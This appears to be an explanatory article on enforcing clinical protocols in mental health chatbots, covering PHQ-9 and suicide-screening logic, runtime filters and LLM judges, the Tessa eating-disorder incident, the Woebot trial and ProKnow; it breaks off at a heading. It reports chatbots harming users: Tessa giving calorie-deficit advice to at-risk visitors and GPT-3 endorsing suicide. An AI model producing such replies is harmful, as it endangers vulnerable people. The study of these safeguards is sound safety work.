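# Encoding clinical protocols as runtime constraints on mental health chatbots

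## Clinical protocols and where software can enforce them

A mental health chatbot is a program that talks with people, by text or voice, about distress, symptoms or treatment. The first famous one was ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1966 to imitate a therapist. Until a few years ago, most of its successors also worked from scripts. Newer chatbots can talk about almost anything because they use large language models, which are programs trained on very large collections of text that compose each reply afresh. Many people already discuss their troubles with general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, which were not designed for this purpose. Up to one in five adolescents and young adults had used generative AI for mental health advice, according to a US survey cited in *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues,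 2026).

Clinicians do much of their work from written procedures, called clinical protocols. They screen with fixed questionnaires, follow set steps when a person may be suicidal, and deliver many treatments from a manual. Training a chatbot to follow a protocol doesn't guarantee that it will, so some developers add runtime constraints, which are software that limits or changes the chatbot's replies while it is in use. How much this software can achieve depends partly on the protocol, because some protocols are close to arithmetic and others require a trained person's judgement.

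### Three kinds of protocol

The nine-item Patient Health Questionnaire, or PHQ-9, is a validated depression screening questionnaire with fixed items and scoring. Each item names one symptom, and the person reports how often it has bothered them over the past two weeks. Answers are scored 0 ("not at all"), 1 ("several days"), 2 ("more than half the days") or 3 ("nearly every day"), so the total ranges from 0 to 27. Mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression start at totals of 5, 10, 15 and 20. A total of 10 or more usually counts as a positive screen.

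Item 9 covers thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself, and it needs its own rule. Someone who answers "nearly every day" to item 9 and "not at all" to the other eight has a total score of 3, which is in the minimal range, so software that checks only the total would miss that person.

A few lines of code can add up the score and apply the cut-off without error, but whether 10 is the right cut-off is a clinical question. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* cites a meta-analysis of 44,503 participants in which a cut-off of 10 performed best against semi-structured diagnostic interviews. It identified 85% of people with major depression and correctly ruled it out in 85% of those without it. In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, which drew on 100 studies, the best cut-off in individual studies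 ranged from 3 to 18, with a median of 10. Half of those studies had 28 or fewer cases of major depression, so much of the spread is probably noise. After a positive screen, a clinician still has to rule out bereavement, physical illness and a history of mania before making a diagnosis.

An escalation pathway sets out how to question a person who may be at risk, judge the risk, give crisis contacts and bring in a human. Many services use the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a short series of plain questions, for the first step. According to the Columbia Lighthouse Project's *A Unique Suicide Risk Screening Tool*, people need no mental health training to ask them. On the primary care form of the *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale*, question 1 is about wishing to be dead and question 2 is about thoughts of killing oneself. If the answer to question 2 is "no", the interviewer goes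 straight to question 6, on past suicidal behaviour or preparation. If it is "yes", the interviewer first asks questions 3, 4 and 5, which cover method, intention and a worked-out plan.

The last question answered "yes" determines the response. If that is question 1 or 2, the person gets a behavioural health referral. If it is question 4 or 5, or if there was suicidal behaviour within the past three months, the form prescribes a consultation and patient safety precautions.

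Branching of this sort is easy to program, but the thresholds are not universal. When question 3 is the highest question answered "yes", the primary care form calls for a consultation, while the outpatient form, the *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2022), calls only for a referral. The Columbia Lighthouse Project leaves organisations to set their own criteria for what happens next. Whoever builds the chatbot therefore has to choose these criteria, which is a clinical decision even when it looks like a configuration setting. People also give answers like "not really, not lately", which a person or the software has to classify as "yes" or "no".

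Screening finds the risk and does nothing else about it. For a patient who can safely go home, the next step is often a safety plan. Foster, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk*, describe the widely used Stanley-Brown version, which patient and clinician write together in six steps:

1. the warning signs that come before a crisis
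2. things the person can do alone to cope
3. people and places that offer distraction
4. people to ask for help
5. professionals and crisis services to contact
6. ways to make the surroundings safer

Foster and colleagues report that safety planning reduces suicidal behaviour among adults by about 43% (relative risk 0.57). Part of that effect may come from human contact, because patients in the best-known study also received structured follow-up phone calls. That study followed 1,640 emergency patients at US veterans' hospitals and found about 45% less suicidal behaviour over six months. *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* describes it as quasi-experimental, whereas Foster and colleagues call it a randomised trial. In a survey of 513 emergency nursing directors, only 15% of departments routinely provided every recommended element of safety planning, so requiring perfect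 delivery from a chatbot would hold it to a higher standard than most of these departments meet.

Step five usually includes a crisis line. In the United States that is 988, which people can call, text or reach by online chat. According to *988 Frequently Asked Questions* from SAMHSA, the federal agency for mental health and substance use services, a counsellor asks about the person's safety, listens, gives support and shares local resources. Counsellors involve 911 emergency services for a small percentage of callers, when they cannot reduce an imminent risk to life during the call. When a chatbot displays the number, the person still has to contact the line to get any of this help.

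Treatment manuals leave more decisions open. The World Health Organization's *Problem Management Plus (PM+)* (2018) is a manual for helping adults in communities exposed to adversity such as war or chronic poverty. Helpers without a mental health background can deliver it after at least 80 hours of classroom training and supervised practice. Clients attend five weekly sessions, usually 90 minutes long. According to *Scoping review of the literature on the application and usefulness*, they learn four strategies: managing stress, managing problems, "get going, keep doing" (taking up activities again) and strengthening social support. The manual teaches these in order, each building on the one before. It excludes people who plan to end their life in the near future.

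WHO supplies example dialogues and tells helpers to follow them as closely as possible. It also warns that reading them aloud is a poor way to build a relationship with a client, and it lets helpers depart from the script when they find a more sensitive way to explain something. Protocol fidelity is how closely a conversation follows the steps of the protocol it is meant to deliver. Software can enforce the order of the strategies fairly easily, but fidelity involves much more than order.

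### How a language model produces a reply

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When a user sends a message, the chatbot's software combines the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far and the new message into one text, the prompt. The model then computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a marker that ends the reply.

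The model doesn't look anything up in a protocol during this loop unless someone has put the protocol in the prompt. Even then, the protocol is only more text that makes some continuations more likely and others less likely, and the model can still produce an unlikely one.

Older ways of checking a chatbot don't work for language models. In *Contextualizing Clinical Benchmarks*, Flathers, Dwyer and colleagues distinguish three designs. A rule-based chatbot follows a decision tree, and a tester can test every branch. A machine-learning chatbot accepts freer input but picks its answer from an approved list, so a tester can read the whole list. A language model has no such list, and its reply depends on the phrasing of the prompt, the history of the conversation and chance. Flathers and colleagues conclude that exhaustive safety testing is mathematically infeasible.

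### One message through the system

Runtime constraints act at particular points in this process and can be hard or soft. A constraint is hard when ordinary program code determines what happens, and soft when the developer instructs the model and relies on it to comply.

A user of an app that delivers a programme like PM+, now in the stage on managing stress, might type, "I did the exercise twice but honestly I'm tired of all of it." This could mean that the user is bored with the exercise or tired of being alive.

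Before the language model replies, the message can go to a risk classifier, a model that labels messages or conversations as showing risk or not. Some systems wait for the label, while others run the classifier alongside the conversation and intervene when it detects risk. Vossen and colleagues tested an assistant of the first kind with Dutch-speaking adults in Belgium. According to Olisaeloka and colleagues, when it detected a high-risk topic, the software bypassed ChatGPT entirely and sent rule-based text pointing to crisis lines. The switch is a hard constraint because code makes it every time the label is "risk", but the label is a statistical estimate. If "tired of all of it" scores just under the threshold, the software doesn't send the crisis text.

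Developers can lower the threshold for flagging a message, or make the system fail-closed, so that it treats anything uncertain as dangerous. The makers of Clare R, a chatbot for anxiety, depression and loneliness, moved in this direction by having its filter deliberately flag too much and sending the flagged content to human reviewers. This is workable when there are reviewers, but without them a user who is only bored gets a crisis message.

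In systems with a stage controller, the controller acts next. It is typically a state machine, a program that keeps the conversation in one named stage until a stated condition is met. The order of stages is then a hard constraint, because the model cannot change the stage. Enforcement of the condition can be much less strict, because deciding whether "I did the exercise twice" completes the stage requires interpretation. If a language model interprets the sentence, the controller is only as reliable as that interpretation.

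Retrieval fetches passages from a chosen collection and puts them in the prompt, in this case perhaps the manual's page on what to do when an exercise does not help. Code selects the passages but does not control how the model uses them. Some developers have added controls on the response. TeaBot, a chatbot for university students in Kyrgyzstan, combined retrieval with a classifier for distorted thinking and could abstain when the classifier's confidence was low.

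The prompt, which contains the developer's instructions to the model, is the weakest place to enforce a protocol, but it can still achieve a lot. Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, put a whole treatment session into a system prompt for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The treatment was behavioural activation, in which people with depression plan activities likely to improve their mood. The prompt set out seven phases, each with a goal, completion criteria and examples of good and bad dialogue. It instructed the model to write a marker at the start of each phase, and it repeated the format instructions at its beginning and end because models tend to drift from instructions in long conversations.

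The chatbot completed all seven phases in each of 48 sessions, but the users were also GPT-4o, playing patients from written case descriptions. Clinicians who read the transcripts found these patients unusually easy, rating the difficulty of conducting the sessions at 1.23 on average on a scale from 0 to 6. In early tests with team members playing users, Kuhlmeier and colleagues had found that giving the chatbot more conversational freedom made it follow the protocol less well, and they prioritized moving through the phases in order. The result shows that a prompt can keep a chatbot to a sequence of seven phases when users don't resist, but the sessions didn't test users who had grown tired of the process.

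Code can also restrict which tokens the model chooses as it generates text. At each step, constrained decoding blocks every token that would break a given format or rule. This is a hard constraint because the forbidden text cannot appear, but it guarantees only the form of the output. For example, code can force the model to record an answer to a PHQ-9 item as 0, 1, 2 or 3, but the model can still record a 1 when the person meant 3.

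The last place software can enforce a protocol is a check on the draft reply before the user sees it. This check may be a rule layer, which is a set of if-then rules that code applies to a message or draft outside the language model. For instance, if the user's message mentions suicide and the draft contains no crisis contact, the code adds one. The check may also be another classifier or an LLM judge, which is a language model asked to decide whether a text meets a criterion. In all three designs, code can block or replace the draft, so the consequence is hard. But an LLM judge's decision is soft, as with a prompt, because the judge is also a model following instructions. Researchers also use such judges to grade whole conversations afterward. *Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Psychotherapy Fidelity Assessment* (Kamaleddin, Mirjalili and colleagues, 2026) uses language models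 to rate fidelity in therapist training. When a study's results depend on a judge, the judge's agreement with clinicians matters as much as the score it gives.

Few systems enforce protocols at every possible point. The generative version of Woebot, a self-help app for low mood and anxiety, did so at four. A classifier screened each incoming message, a retrieval step searched a library the company had curated, the prompt carried extra safety instructions, and a group of classifiers filtered the draft for hate, sexual violence and self-harm. In *A Prompt Engineering Framework for Large Language Model–Based Mental Health Chatbots*, Boit and Patil (2025) propose much the same design, with therapists overseeing it, but have not yet tested it.

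### Misses and misfires

Whether any of these constraints is worth having depends on whether it holds in open conversation, where people digress, hint and refuse. It also depends on who is harmed when the constraint misses a real risk or misfires on a person who was in no danger.

Sensitivity is the share of true risk cases that a test catches, and specificity is the share of safe cases that it does not flag. In the original validation study of the PHQ-9, mental health professionals interviewed 580 primary care patients and found major depression in 41. On the PHQ-9, 36 of those 41 patients had scored 10 or more, a sensitivity of 88%. Of the other 539 patients, 472 had scored below 10, a specificity of 88%.

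Although sensitivity and specificity were both 88%, only about a third of the positive screens were right. Of the people who scored above the cutoff, 36 had major depression and 67 did not, because the condition was uncommon in the sample. Risk is likely to be much rarer in a chatbot's traffic. If one message in a thousand showed real risk, a classifier with the same sensitivity and specificity would catch 88 of the 100 dangerous messages in 100,000, miss 12, and raise nearly 12,000 false alarms. Sensitivity doesn't count false alarms, so a developer who reports it alone leaves out most of what users would experience.

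The response can be wrong even when the label is right. Under-escalation means responding with less than the risk calls for, such as offering a breathing exercise to someone with a plan to die. Over-escalation means responding with more than the risk calls for, such as sending a block of emergency text to someone who mentions a dark thought. The harm from over-escalation is harder to see, because the person may decide to say less next time.

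Fidelity should be measured separately, because counting completed stages is a poor measure of it. The ten clinicians in the study by Kuhlmeier and colleagues rated the sessions on a 14-item scale for behavioural activation, with 3 out of 6 as the mark for satisfactory delivery. The chatbot averaged 4.03, scoring highest on assessing mood (5.42) and lowest on explaining positive reinforcement (2.92). Although it went through every stage, the clinicians' main complaint was that it did not reason enough about whether a proposed activity was feasible or suited the person.

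### What published systems use

The scoping review by Olisaeloka and colleagues is the broadest count so far of the safety measures developers use. Their search, last updated in July 2025, found 21 studies of purpose-built generative chatbots for mental health, from 11 countries. The most common measure, in 12 studies, was fine-tuning, which means further training of a model on selected material such as therapy transcripts. That happens before use, so it is not a runtime constraint. Prompt engineering, the careful writing of instructions, was the most common runtime constraint but also the least binding. Nine studies reported it, and in some of these it was the main technical safeguard. The review describes four systems with retrieval. Only some systems also surrounded the model with content filters, risk classifiers or rule-based workflows.

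Only two of the 21 studies reported formal monitoring of adverse events, and none defined an adverse event for a generative chatbot. Few studies ran formal performance tests before release, and few reported the sensitivity or specificity of their crisis classifiers.

Both studies that monitored their chatbot's behaviour found problems. Woebot's developers tested their system with up to 42 invented user personas and saw no violations. In the two-week trial that followed, they recorded four instances of undesired behaviour, including a message that endorsed being hungover, but no serious harm. In the trial of Therabot, a chatbot for depression, anxiety and eating disorders, clinicians supervised all the replies and stepped in 13 times to correct problems such as inappropriate medical advice.

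Olisaeloka and colleagues conclude that layered systems appeared to outperform simpler ones, and that systems relying mainly on prompts showed the most visible failures. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The studies differed in design, population and how thoroughly they looked for problems, and they lacked common measures, so their results can only be compared roughly. The review also under-represents commercial products, which may have unpublished safeguards, and many of the models it covers, such as GPT-3.5, are now several generations old.

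Evidence from real use is limited across the field. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, a systematic review, found ten studies of language models in treatment support, five of which used written vignettes. Some trials with real participants left out the people escalation pathways are meant for. Five of the 21 studies in the scoping review excluded anyone with suicidal thoughts.

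## Tessa: a scripted eating-disorder programme that was given a language model

Tessa was a chatbot for preventing eating disorders. At first it could send only sentences that people had written for it, which is the tightest runtime constraint a chatbot can have. The company that operated it added a generative feature in 2022, and in 2023 Tessa gave weight-loss advice to visitors to an eating-disorder charity's website.

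### The scripted programme

Tessa grew out of Student Bodies, an online course that uses cognitive behavioural methods to reduce worries about weight and shape. The course worked better when a human moderator encouraged participants, but moderators are too expensive for a programme meant to reach many people. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes the team's attempt to provide some of that encouragement with software.

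They turned the course into an introduction and eight conversations for women aged 18 to 30 at risk of an eating disorder, on subjects such as the thin-body ideal, exercise and bingeing. Tessa went through these in a fixed order, sending a short prewritten message and waiting for the user to type an answer before sending the next. Where the script branched, an algorithm classified the answer as positive, negative or unsure to choose the next message. The algorithm belonged to X2AI, which ran the platform and later renamed itself Cass. Certain keywords could also interrupt the script, for instance to start a crisis module.

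*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that the algorithm meant Tessa was never truly rule-based, and Chan and colleagues themselves call it a hybrid. But the algorithm only chose between prewritten lines, so clinicians could read every reply before any user saw it. A scripted reply may still not suit the message it answers.

The programme did some good in a randomised trial, *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021), which assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to either the chatbot or a waiting list. Worries about weight and shape fell slightly more in the chatbot group, by about a fifth of a standard deviation at both three and six months. Overall eating-disorder symptoms also fell more at three months (d = −0.29), but the difference was no longer significant at six. The trial found no effect on depression, anxiety or how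 far women had adopted the thin ideal.

At six months, the odds of staying free of an eating disorder were about twice as high with the chatbot as on the waiting list (odds ratio 2.13, 95% confidence interval 1.26 to 3.59). That is a large effect for a programme that barely changed the risk factors. A waiting list is also easy to outperform, and comparing against one can't separate the effect of this chatbot from the effect of getting any programme.

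### Answers the script did not anticipate

Over six months, Chan and colleagues read the transcripts of 2,409 users, who had sent 52,129 comments. The most common problem was that Tessa couldn't respond sensibly to answers its authors hadn't foreseen.

The early script praised most answers. When Tessa asked users when they had felt best about their bodies, one wrote, "When I was underweight and could see my bones." The scripted response began, "It is awesome that you can recognize a moment when you felt confident". When Tessa invited another user to set a small healthy-eating goal, the user wrote "Don't eat", and Tessa told them to "pat yourself on the back for doing this hard work".

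The team replaced most of the praise with neutral wording and wrote extra branches for negative answers. If a user answered "Don't eat", the chatbot now thanked them for thinking about the question. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the new reply no longer gave praise that could endorse not eating, but still didn't address the problem. This is under-escalation, and scriptwriters can fix it only by foreseeing the answer and writing a branch for it.

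The crisis module made the opposite mistake. One user wrote "I'm only hurting myself with these conversations" in answer to a question about negative body talk, and the words "hurting myself" triggered a question about suicide. She answered no, but the conversation looped for another ten lines until she wrote "I broke the bot" and left for good. The team switched off keyword triggers that had nothing to do with the programme but kept this one in case it caught a real crisis. It fired nine times during the study. Chan and colleagues don't report how many of the nine were real crises or how many crises the keywords missed, so the trigger's sensitivity and specificity are unknown.

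The reviewers spent at most 60 hours finding these faults. After many changes, they found only a few minor errors in the last 26,305 lines of user comments. They had no scoring rubric and didn't measure whether they agreed with each other, so this result rests on the team's judgement. Still, repairing a script has a great advantage over repairing a prompt because a corrected line reads the same for every later user.

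### The upgrade and the diet advice

In February 2022 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity that had helped to fund Tessa, put the chatbot on its website for visitors at risk of an eating disorder. Later that year Cass added what it called an "enhanced question and answer feature", which used generative AI to compose new replies. The scripted Tessa had answered unexpected questions with lines such as "I'm still learning so I don't have a good answer for that yet". A language model was an obvious way to fix this, but it meant that Tessa could send replies no one had approved.

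Michiel Rauws, the chief executive of Cass, said that the feature drew only on authoritative sources and that its generated answers carried disclaimers, according to The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023). Neither measure dealt with the main danger. Losing one or two pounds a week is conventional advice for people who need to lose weight for their health, so a reputable source may well contain it. The advice was dangerous on NEDA's website because people with eating disorders were likely to read it.

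The failure became public during a dispute about NEDA's human helpline. Nearly 70,000 people had used the helpline in the previous year, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. In March 2023 NEDA told volunteers that it would close the helpline and "begin to pivot" to Tessa. It later denied that the chatbot was a replacement. News of the closure led many people to try Tessa.

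One of them was Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), she first asked how Tessa supported people with eating disorders, and the answer included resources on "healthy eating habits". When she asked for details, Tessa told her that she could lose one to two pounds a week and should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day, with a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Screenshots seen by The Wall Street Journal for *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023) also showed advice to count calories and weigh herself daily. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, tried Tessa and got similar recommendations.

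According to Maxwell, as Fortune (2023) reported, the first response to her claims was a social media post calling them a lie, which disappeared after she sent screenshots. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than a day after receiving the screenshots.

HuffPost's *The National Eating Disorders Association Disabled Its Chatbot* (2023) reports that NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, first said Tessa had been "attacked". Cass pointed to a 600% surge in traffic and to "bad actors trying to trick Tessa", but thanked those who had tested it out of concern. After confirming the generative feature, Rauws told Michigan Public that NEDA's contract covered the change. Thompson replied that nobody had told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved it. NEDA and Cass both apologised.

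Maxwell opened with a question that any visitor might ask, and Tessa suggested a calorie deficit after only a request for more detail. Some of the traffic may well have been hostile, but the alleged attack explains little of Tessa's behaviour.

Thompson also told The Wall Street Journal that Cass, Tessa's vendor, had counted about 25 unhealthy messages among the 25,000 exchanged over that holiday weekend, or 0.1%. If that total includes users' messages, the unhealthy share of Tessa's own replies was higher. She added that 5,200 people had used Tessa before then without complaints to NEDA, but Michigan Public found that in October 2022 the head of another eating-disorder organisation had sent NEDA screenshots of Tessa recommending fruit over "an unhealthy snack like a bag of chips". NEDA had passed the screenshots on. Rauws described another incident in early 2023, involving a generated answer.

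Rauws said the snack advice was part of Tessa's scripted language. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who had helped lead the original team, said her team hadn't written it. If both are right, someone added lines to the script that its clinical authors never approved, which would mean that a script's safety depends on controlling who can edit it.

It is unknown how much harm the advice did. The people named in the press were testing Tessa, and the reports don't identify anyone who followed its advice and became ill. Maxwell, however, wrote that everything Tessa suggested had earlier contributed to her own eating disorder. Visitors also lost the helpline, which closed at about the same time as Tessa went offline.

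Tessa had by then failed in two ways. The scripted version praised the answer "Don't eat" because nobody had foreseen it, and the generative version gave diet advice because it could send text that nobody had approved. Using a language model to fix the first problem creates the second unless something else constrains the model.

### Woebot with and without a language model

The trial of the generative Woebot, reported in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025), produced data on both problems. The company that made Woebot ran the trial and randomly assigned 160 US adults to a generative version (81 people) or a scripted one (79) for two weeks in October 2023. Most of the generated text came from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model now several generations old. The trial excluded people who had attempted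 suicide in the past year or who had suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent.

Cass had added a language model to Tessa to answer open questions, whereas the generative version of Woebot used one much more narrowly, within set exercises such as challenging a negative thought. A classifier checked whether each message was on topic, and the software steered users back to the exercise if it wasn't. Code also checked each draft reply for banned words and correct formatting.

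The language model clearly made Woebot's summaries of users' problems more accurate. Both versions summarised the user's problem and asked whether the summary was right. Users confirmed it in 286 of 292 cases (98%) with the generative version and 178 of 258 (69%) with the scripted one. The scripted summaries were therefore wrong nearly a third of the time, even though Woebot's developers had years of practice at writing scripts. Users' satisfaction and sense of a bond with Woebot were about the same in both groups, though the trial was too small to test for differences.

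Staff checked all 2,207 generated replies for departures from the script and passed every one. A reply failed if it gave advice or a diagnosis, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question. The hangover message mentioned earlier passed under these criteria, as did three unexpected replies in Spanish. The paper counts the Spanish replies as passes in its results but describes them as "a guardrail break" in its limitations.

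The trial found no failures in 2,207 replies, but that result is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.14%, which is higher than Cass's figure of 0.1% for Tessa. A chatbot that failed at Tessa's reported rate would have about an 11% chance of producing 2,207 replies without a failure. Both calculations treat the replies as independent, which overstates the strength of the evidence because the replies came from only 81 people. The staff also didn't check the scripted replies for harm, so the trial can't show which version was safer overall.

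Woebot Health discontinued the app in 2025, which *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* links to regulatory uncertainty and a wider preference for generative systems. Some developers in the eating-disorder field still use scripts. JEM, a rule-based chatbot about body image and eating disorders, is in public use in Australia and Canada. Sharp and Hu (2026), in *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada*, report high satisfaction among 230 users, but the survey was voluntary and probably missed users who gave up in frustration.

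### A filter to prevent another Tessa

Reddy and Reddy (2025), in *Preventing Another Tessa*, propose to keep the language model and surround it with checks. Their design has four parts:

1. Code compares the user's message with a list of word patterns, such as "lose weight", "deficit", "BMI" or a number followed by "calories", and blocks or reroutes any match.
2. A language model that has the safety policy in its prompt writes an answer and then a verdict in a fixed format, stating whether the exchange is safe and which rules it breaks. If the request itself is harmful, the model leaves the answer empty.
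3. Code reads the verdict before the user sees anything. It discards the answer if the verdict is "unsafe" or if it can't read the verdict at all, which makes the design fail-closed. Even after a "safe" verdict, code scans the answer once more for forbidden words and numbers.
4. If the checks disagree, or the user shows signs of a crisis, the system refuses or passes the conversation to a human.

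The second step produces a soft verdict, which the third step enforces as a hard constraint. Getting the answer and the verdict from one model call also saves the time and expense of a separate judge.

To test the safeguards, Reddy and Reddy used GPT-4o-mini to write 100 prompts. Half were requests for diet advice or other unsafe content, some of them disguised, and half were harmless. Gemma 2 2B, a very small model that Google released in 2024, was both the chatbot and the only judge.

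| Safeguard | Unsafe prompts blocked, of 50 | Time (no safeguard = 1) | Tokens (no safeguard = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Strict system prompt | 11 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Word patterns on the user's message | 26 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| LLM judge on the user's message | 50 (47 in the paper's text) | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| LLM judge on the draft reply | 50 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Answer and verdict in a single call | 50 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
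| Strict prompt, word patterns and both judges | 50 | 1.7 | 4.8 |

The strict prompt's low score is evidence against relying on instructions alone, at least with a model this small. The perfect scores are harder to interpret, because a program that refused every message would also have scored 50 out of 50. Reddy and Reddy recorded how many harmless prompts each safeguard blocked but don't publish the numbers.

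False alarms matter a great deal here because people with eating disorders talk about weight and calories. The question "How do I stop wanting to lose weight?" would match the first pattern on the list and might be refused. A fail-closed rule adds a refusal whenever the model's verdict is garbled. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Fitzsimmons-Craft, argue in *Safer for Whom?* that refusals suit this field poorly because they can treat ordinary concerns as illness and deny people useful guidance.

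Relying on a newer model isn't safe either. Wang and colleagues gave 97 real questions from an eating-disorder forum to three open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.6 27B. The models refused only 0.04% of the time. High-risk replies were about twice as common when the models were given only the question as when they were also given a short description of the user. The models were also markedly less careful with users who reported a high body mass index than with users who reported a low one, although people of any size can have an eating disorder.

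Unlike the provider of a general-purpose chatbot, a charity like NEDA can assume that any visitor may be vulnerable and forbid its chatbot to give anyone weight-loss advice. It makes sense to enforce this ban by checking the chatbot's draft replies rather than users' messages, so that users can still write freely about weight.

It is therefore critical that the judge can recognise subtle harm, and there is reason to doubt that it can. Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Food Noise & False Safety*, tested three small models, one of them a larger sibling of the model that Reddy and Reddy used. In a sample that a specialist clinician reviewed, up to about 30% of replies to neutral requests were unsafe, rising to 68.2% in risky contexts. A model that writes such replies may still recognise them when checking against a list of prohibitions, which is an easier task. But even Wang and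 colleagues' much stronger judge, a version of Claude, rated the risk lower than a clinician did in 18% of cases and higher in only 7%.

The test by Reddy and Reddy shows that a lightweight check can catch recognisable requests for diet advice, but with only 50 such prompts, a perfect score is compatible with missing about one in seventeen. The prompts also differ from what happened at NEDA. Maxwell's first question contained nothing to block, so a check on her message would have let it through. A scan of the replies would probably have caught the calorie figures and the word "deficit", but advice to eat fruit instead of chips contains neither. The prototype left out crisis detection and the handover to a human, so those parts of the design remain untested.

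Reddy and Reddy also describe Tessa as a purely scripted chatbot at the time of the incident, which Cass's own account contradicts. The difference affects the remedy. If the bad advice had been in the script, clinicians could have deleted it. Because a model generated the advice, a filter might have stopped it. But NEDA had no reason to ask for a filter, since it believed it was still running the closed, scripted version. Reddy and Reddy recommend reviewing vendors' changes before release and keeping a way to roll them back. Those measures would have addressed the problem more directly than any filter, and a set of synthetic prompts can't test them.

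## ProKnow: restricting the questions a model can generate

A developer can limit a chatbot to a script of lines that people have approved, filter out replies after the model has written them, or intervene while the model is generating them. In *ProKnow*, Roy, Gaur and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt at the third approach for depression and anxiety screening. They wanted a model to phrase its own follow-up questions but keep to the PHQ-9 and the GAD-7, a similar seven-item questionnaire for anxiety.

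Roy and colleagues had reason to distrust the language models of the time. In a test by Nabla, a health technology company in Paris, GPT-3 had answered the question "Should I kill myself?" with "I think you should". Roy and colleagues worked with much smaller models, including Google's T5 and some they built for the study. All of these models are long out of date, so ProKnow is now of interest mainly for its design and its method of measuring safety.

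### The data and the four scores

The two questionnaires have 16 items between them. For each item, Roy and colleagues collected related questions that people had typed into Google and Bing. Students made a first selection, and then a senior psychiatrist and two psychiatrists in training judged whether each of about 640 questions was relevant and in what order to ask them. Their agreement was too low at first (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The senior psychiatrist then wrote guidelines based on a standard diagnostic interview, the students collected a new set of questions, and agreement rose to about 0.81.

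Each question in the finished data has a tag and a rank. For the GAD-7 item on feeling nervous, anxious or on edge, a yes/no question comes first, followed by questions about the feeling's frequency, its causes, what the person has tried and any other symptoms. A paraphrasing model then expanded the collection to 800,000 entries.

To choose the next question, the algorithm adds up four scores for each candidate:

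1. the probability that the language model gives it
2. how well its tag and rank follow those of the previous question
3. how closely it resembles concepts in a mental health knowledge base
4. how it compares with a "safety lexicon", a list of terms that the team drew from the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 with help from clinicians

The system selects the candidate with the highest total. This is a soft constraint, because a high score on one measure can offset a low score on another. It is also only partly a runtime constraint, since Roy and colleagues describe using the extra scores both to select questions and as a penalty during training.

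### What "89% safer" measures

With the extra scores, the average number of "unsafe matches" in a question from T5 fell from 2.0 to 0.171. Across the four models, the average fell by 86% to 91%, which is presumably the source of the paper's claim of "89% safer" questions. Errors in the order of questions fell by about 96%.

An unsafe match is a term in the question that doesn't appear in the safety lexicon, which makes it a poor measure of harm. For a patient who reported little interest or pleasure in anything, a model without the extra scores proposed "Did you check your dopamine?" and "Did you intend to indulge in risky behaviors?" Both counted as unsafe because the lexicon lacks "dopamine" and "risky behaviors". The first question is odd but harmless, and a clinician might have good reason to ask the second. The lexicon does contain "nothing to live for", so a chatbot could score well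 even if it suggested that a patient had nothing to live for.

The measure is also circular, because an algorithm that selects questions by their match with a lexicon will naturally do well on a measure of that match. Roy and colleagues tested this by adding the scores to T5 one at a time. T5 began with 2.5 unsafe matches per question, and the number stayed there when they added the tag and rank score and then the knowledge base. It dropped to 0.2 only when they added the lexicon. The other two models in the test followed the same pattern. The result shows that the selection worked, but Roy and colleagues report no clinician ratings of whether the questions could hurt anyone.

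The ProKnow paper defines unsafe matches inconsistently. It describes the lexicon as a list of safe terms in one place and as a list of concepts that experts consider unsafe in another. Its formula can't give a result above 1, but the reported averages go up to 2.5. The examples and the numbers both fit a simple count of terms that aren't on a list of approved ones.

Roy and colleagues acknowledge errors in the ranking and report a negative outcome 18% of the time. In one of their examples, the software gave "Do you feel nervous?" and "Do you feel nervous often?" the same rank, although the first should come before the second. Ordinary code can keep questions in order without errors, as Tessa's script did, but ProKnow makes errors because a classifier has to work out where each newly worded question belongs.

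A more serious problem appears in the paper's demonstration. Given a post by someone who felt very low, the software listed four PHQ-9 topics that the post had left open: restlessness, appetite, concentration, and thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm. It then generated three "safe" questions, which covered the first three topics but not the fourth. In a screening, this omission is a failure to escalate, and the safety measure doesn't detect it because it is based only on the words in the generated questions.

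The generated questions also can't replace the items they came from. "Do you feel fidgety or restless?" has no two-week period and no four-point answer scale, so nobody can score the reply from 0 to 3. The PHQ-9's cut-offs were worked out for its own wording, so a chatbot that rewords the items is in effect using a new, unvalidated questionnaire. For a fixed instrument, it is safer to have code display the original items and use the model only to interpret the replies.

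### Blocking tokens

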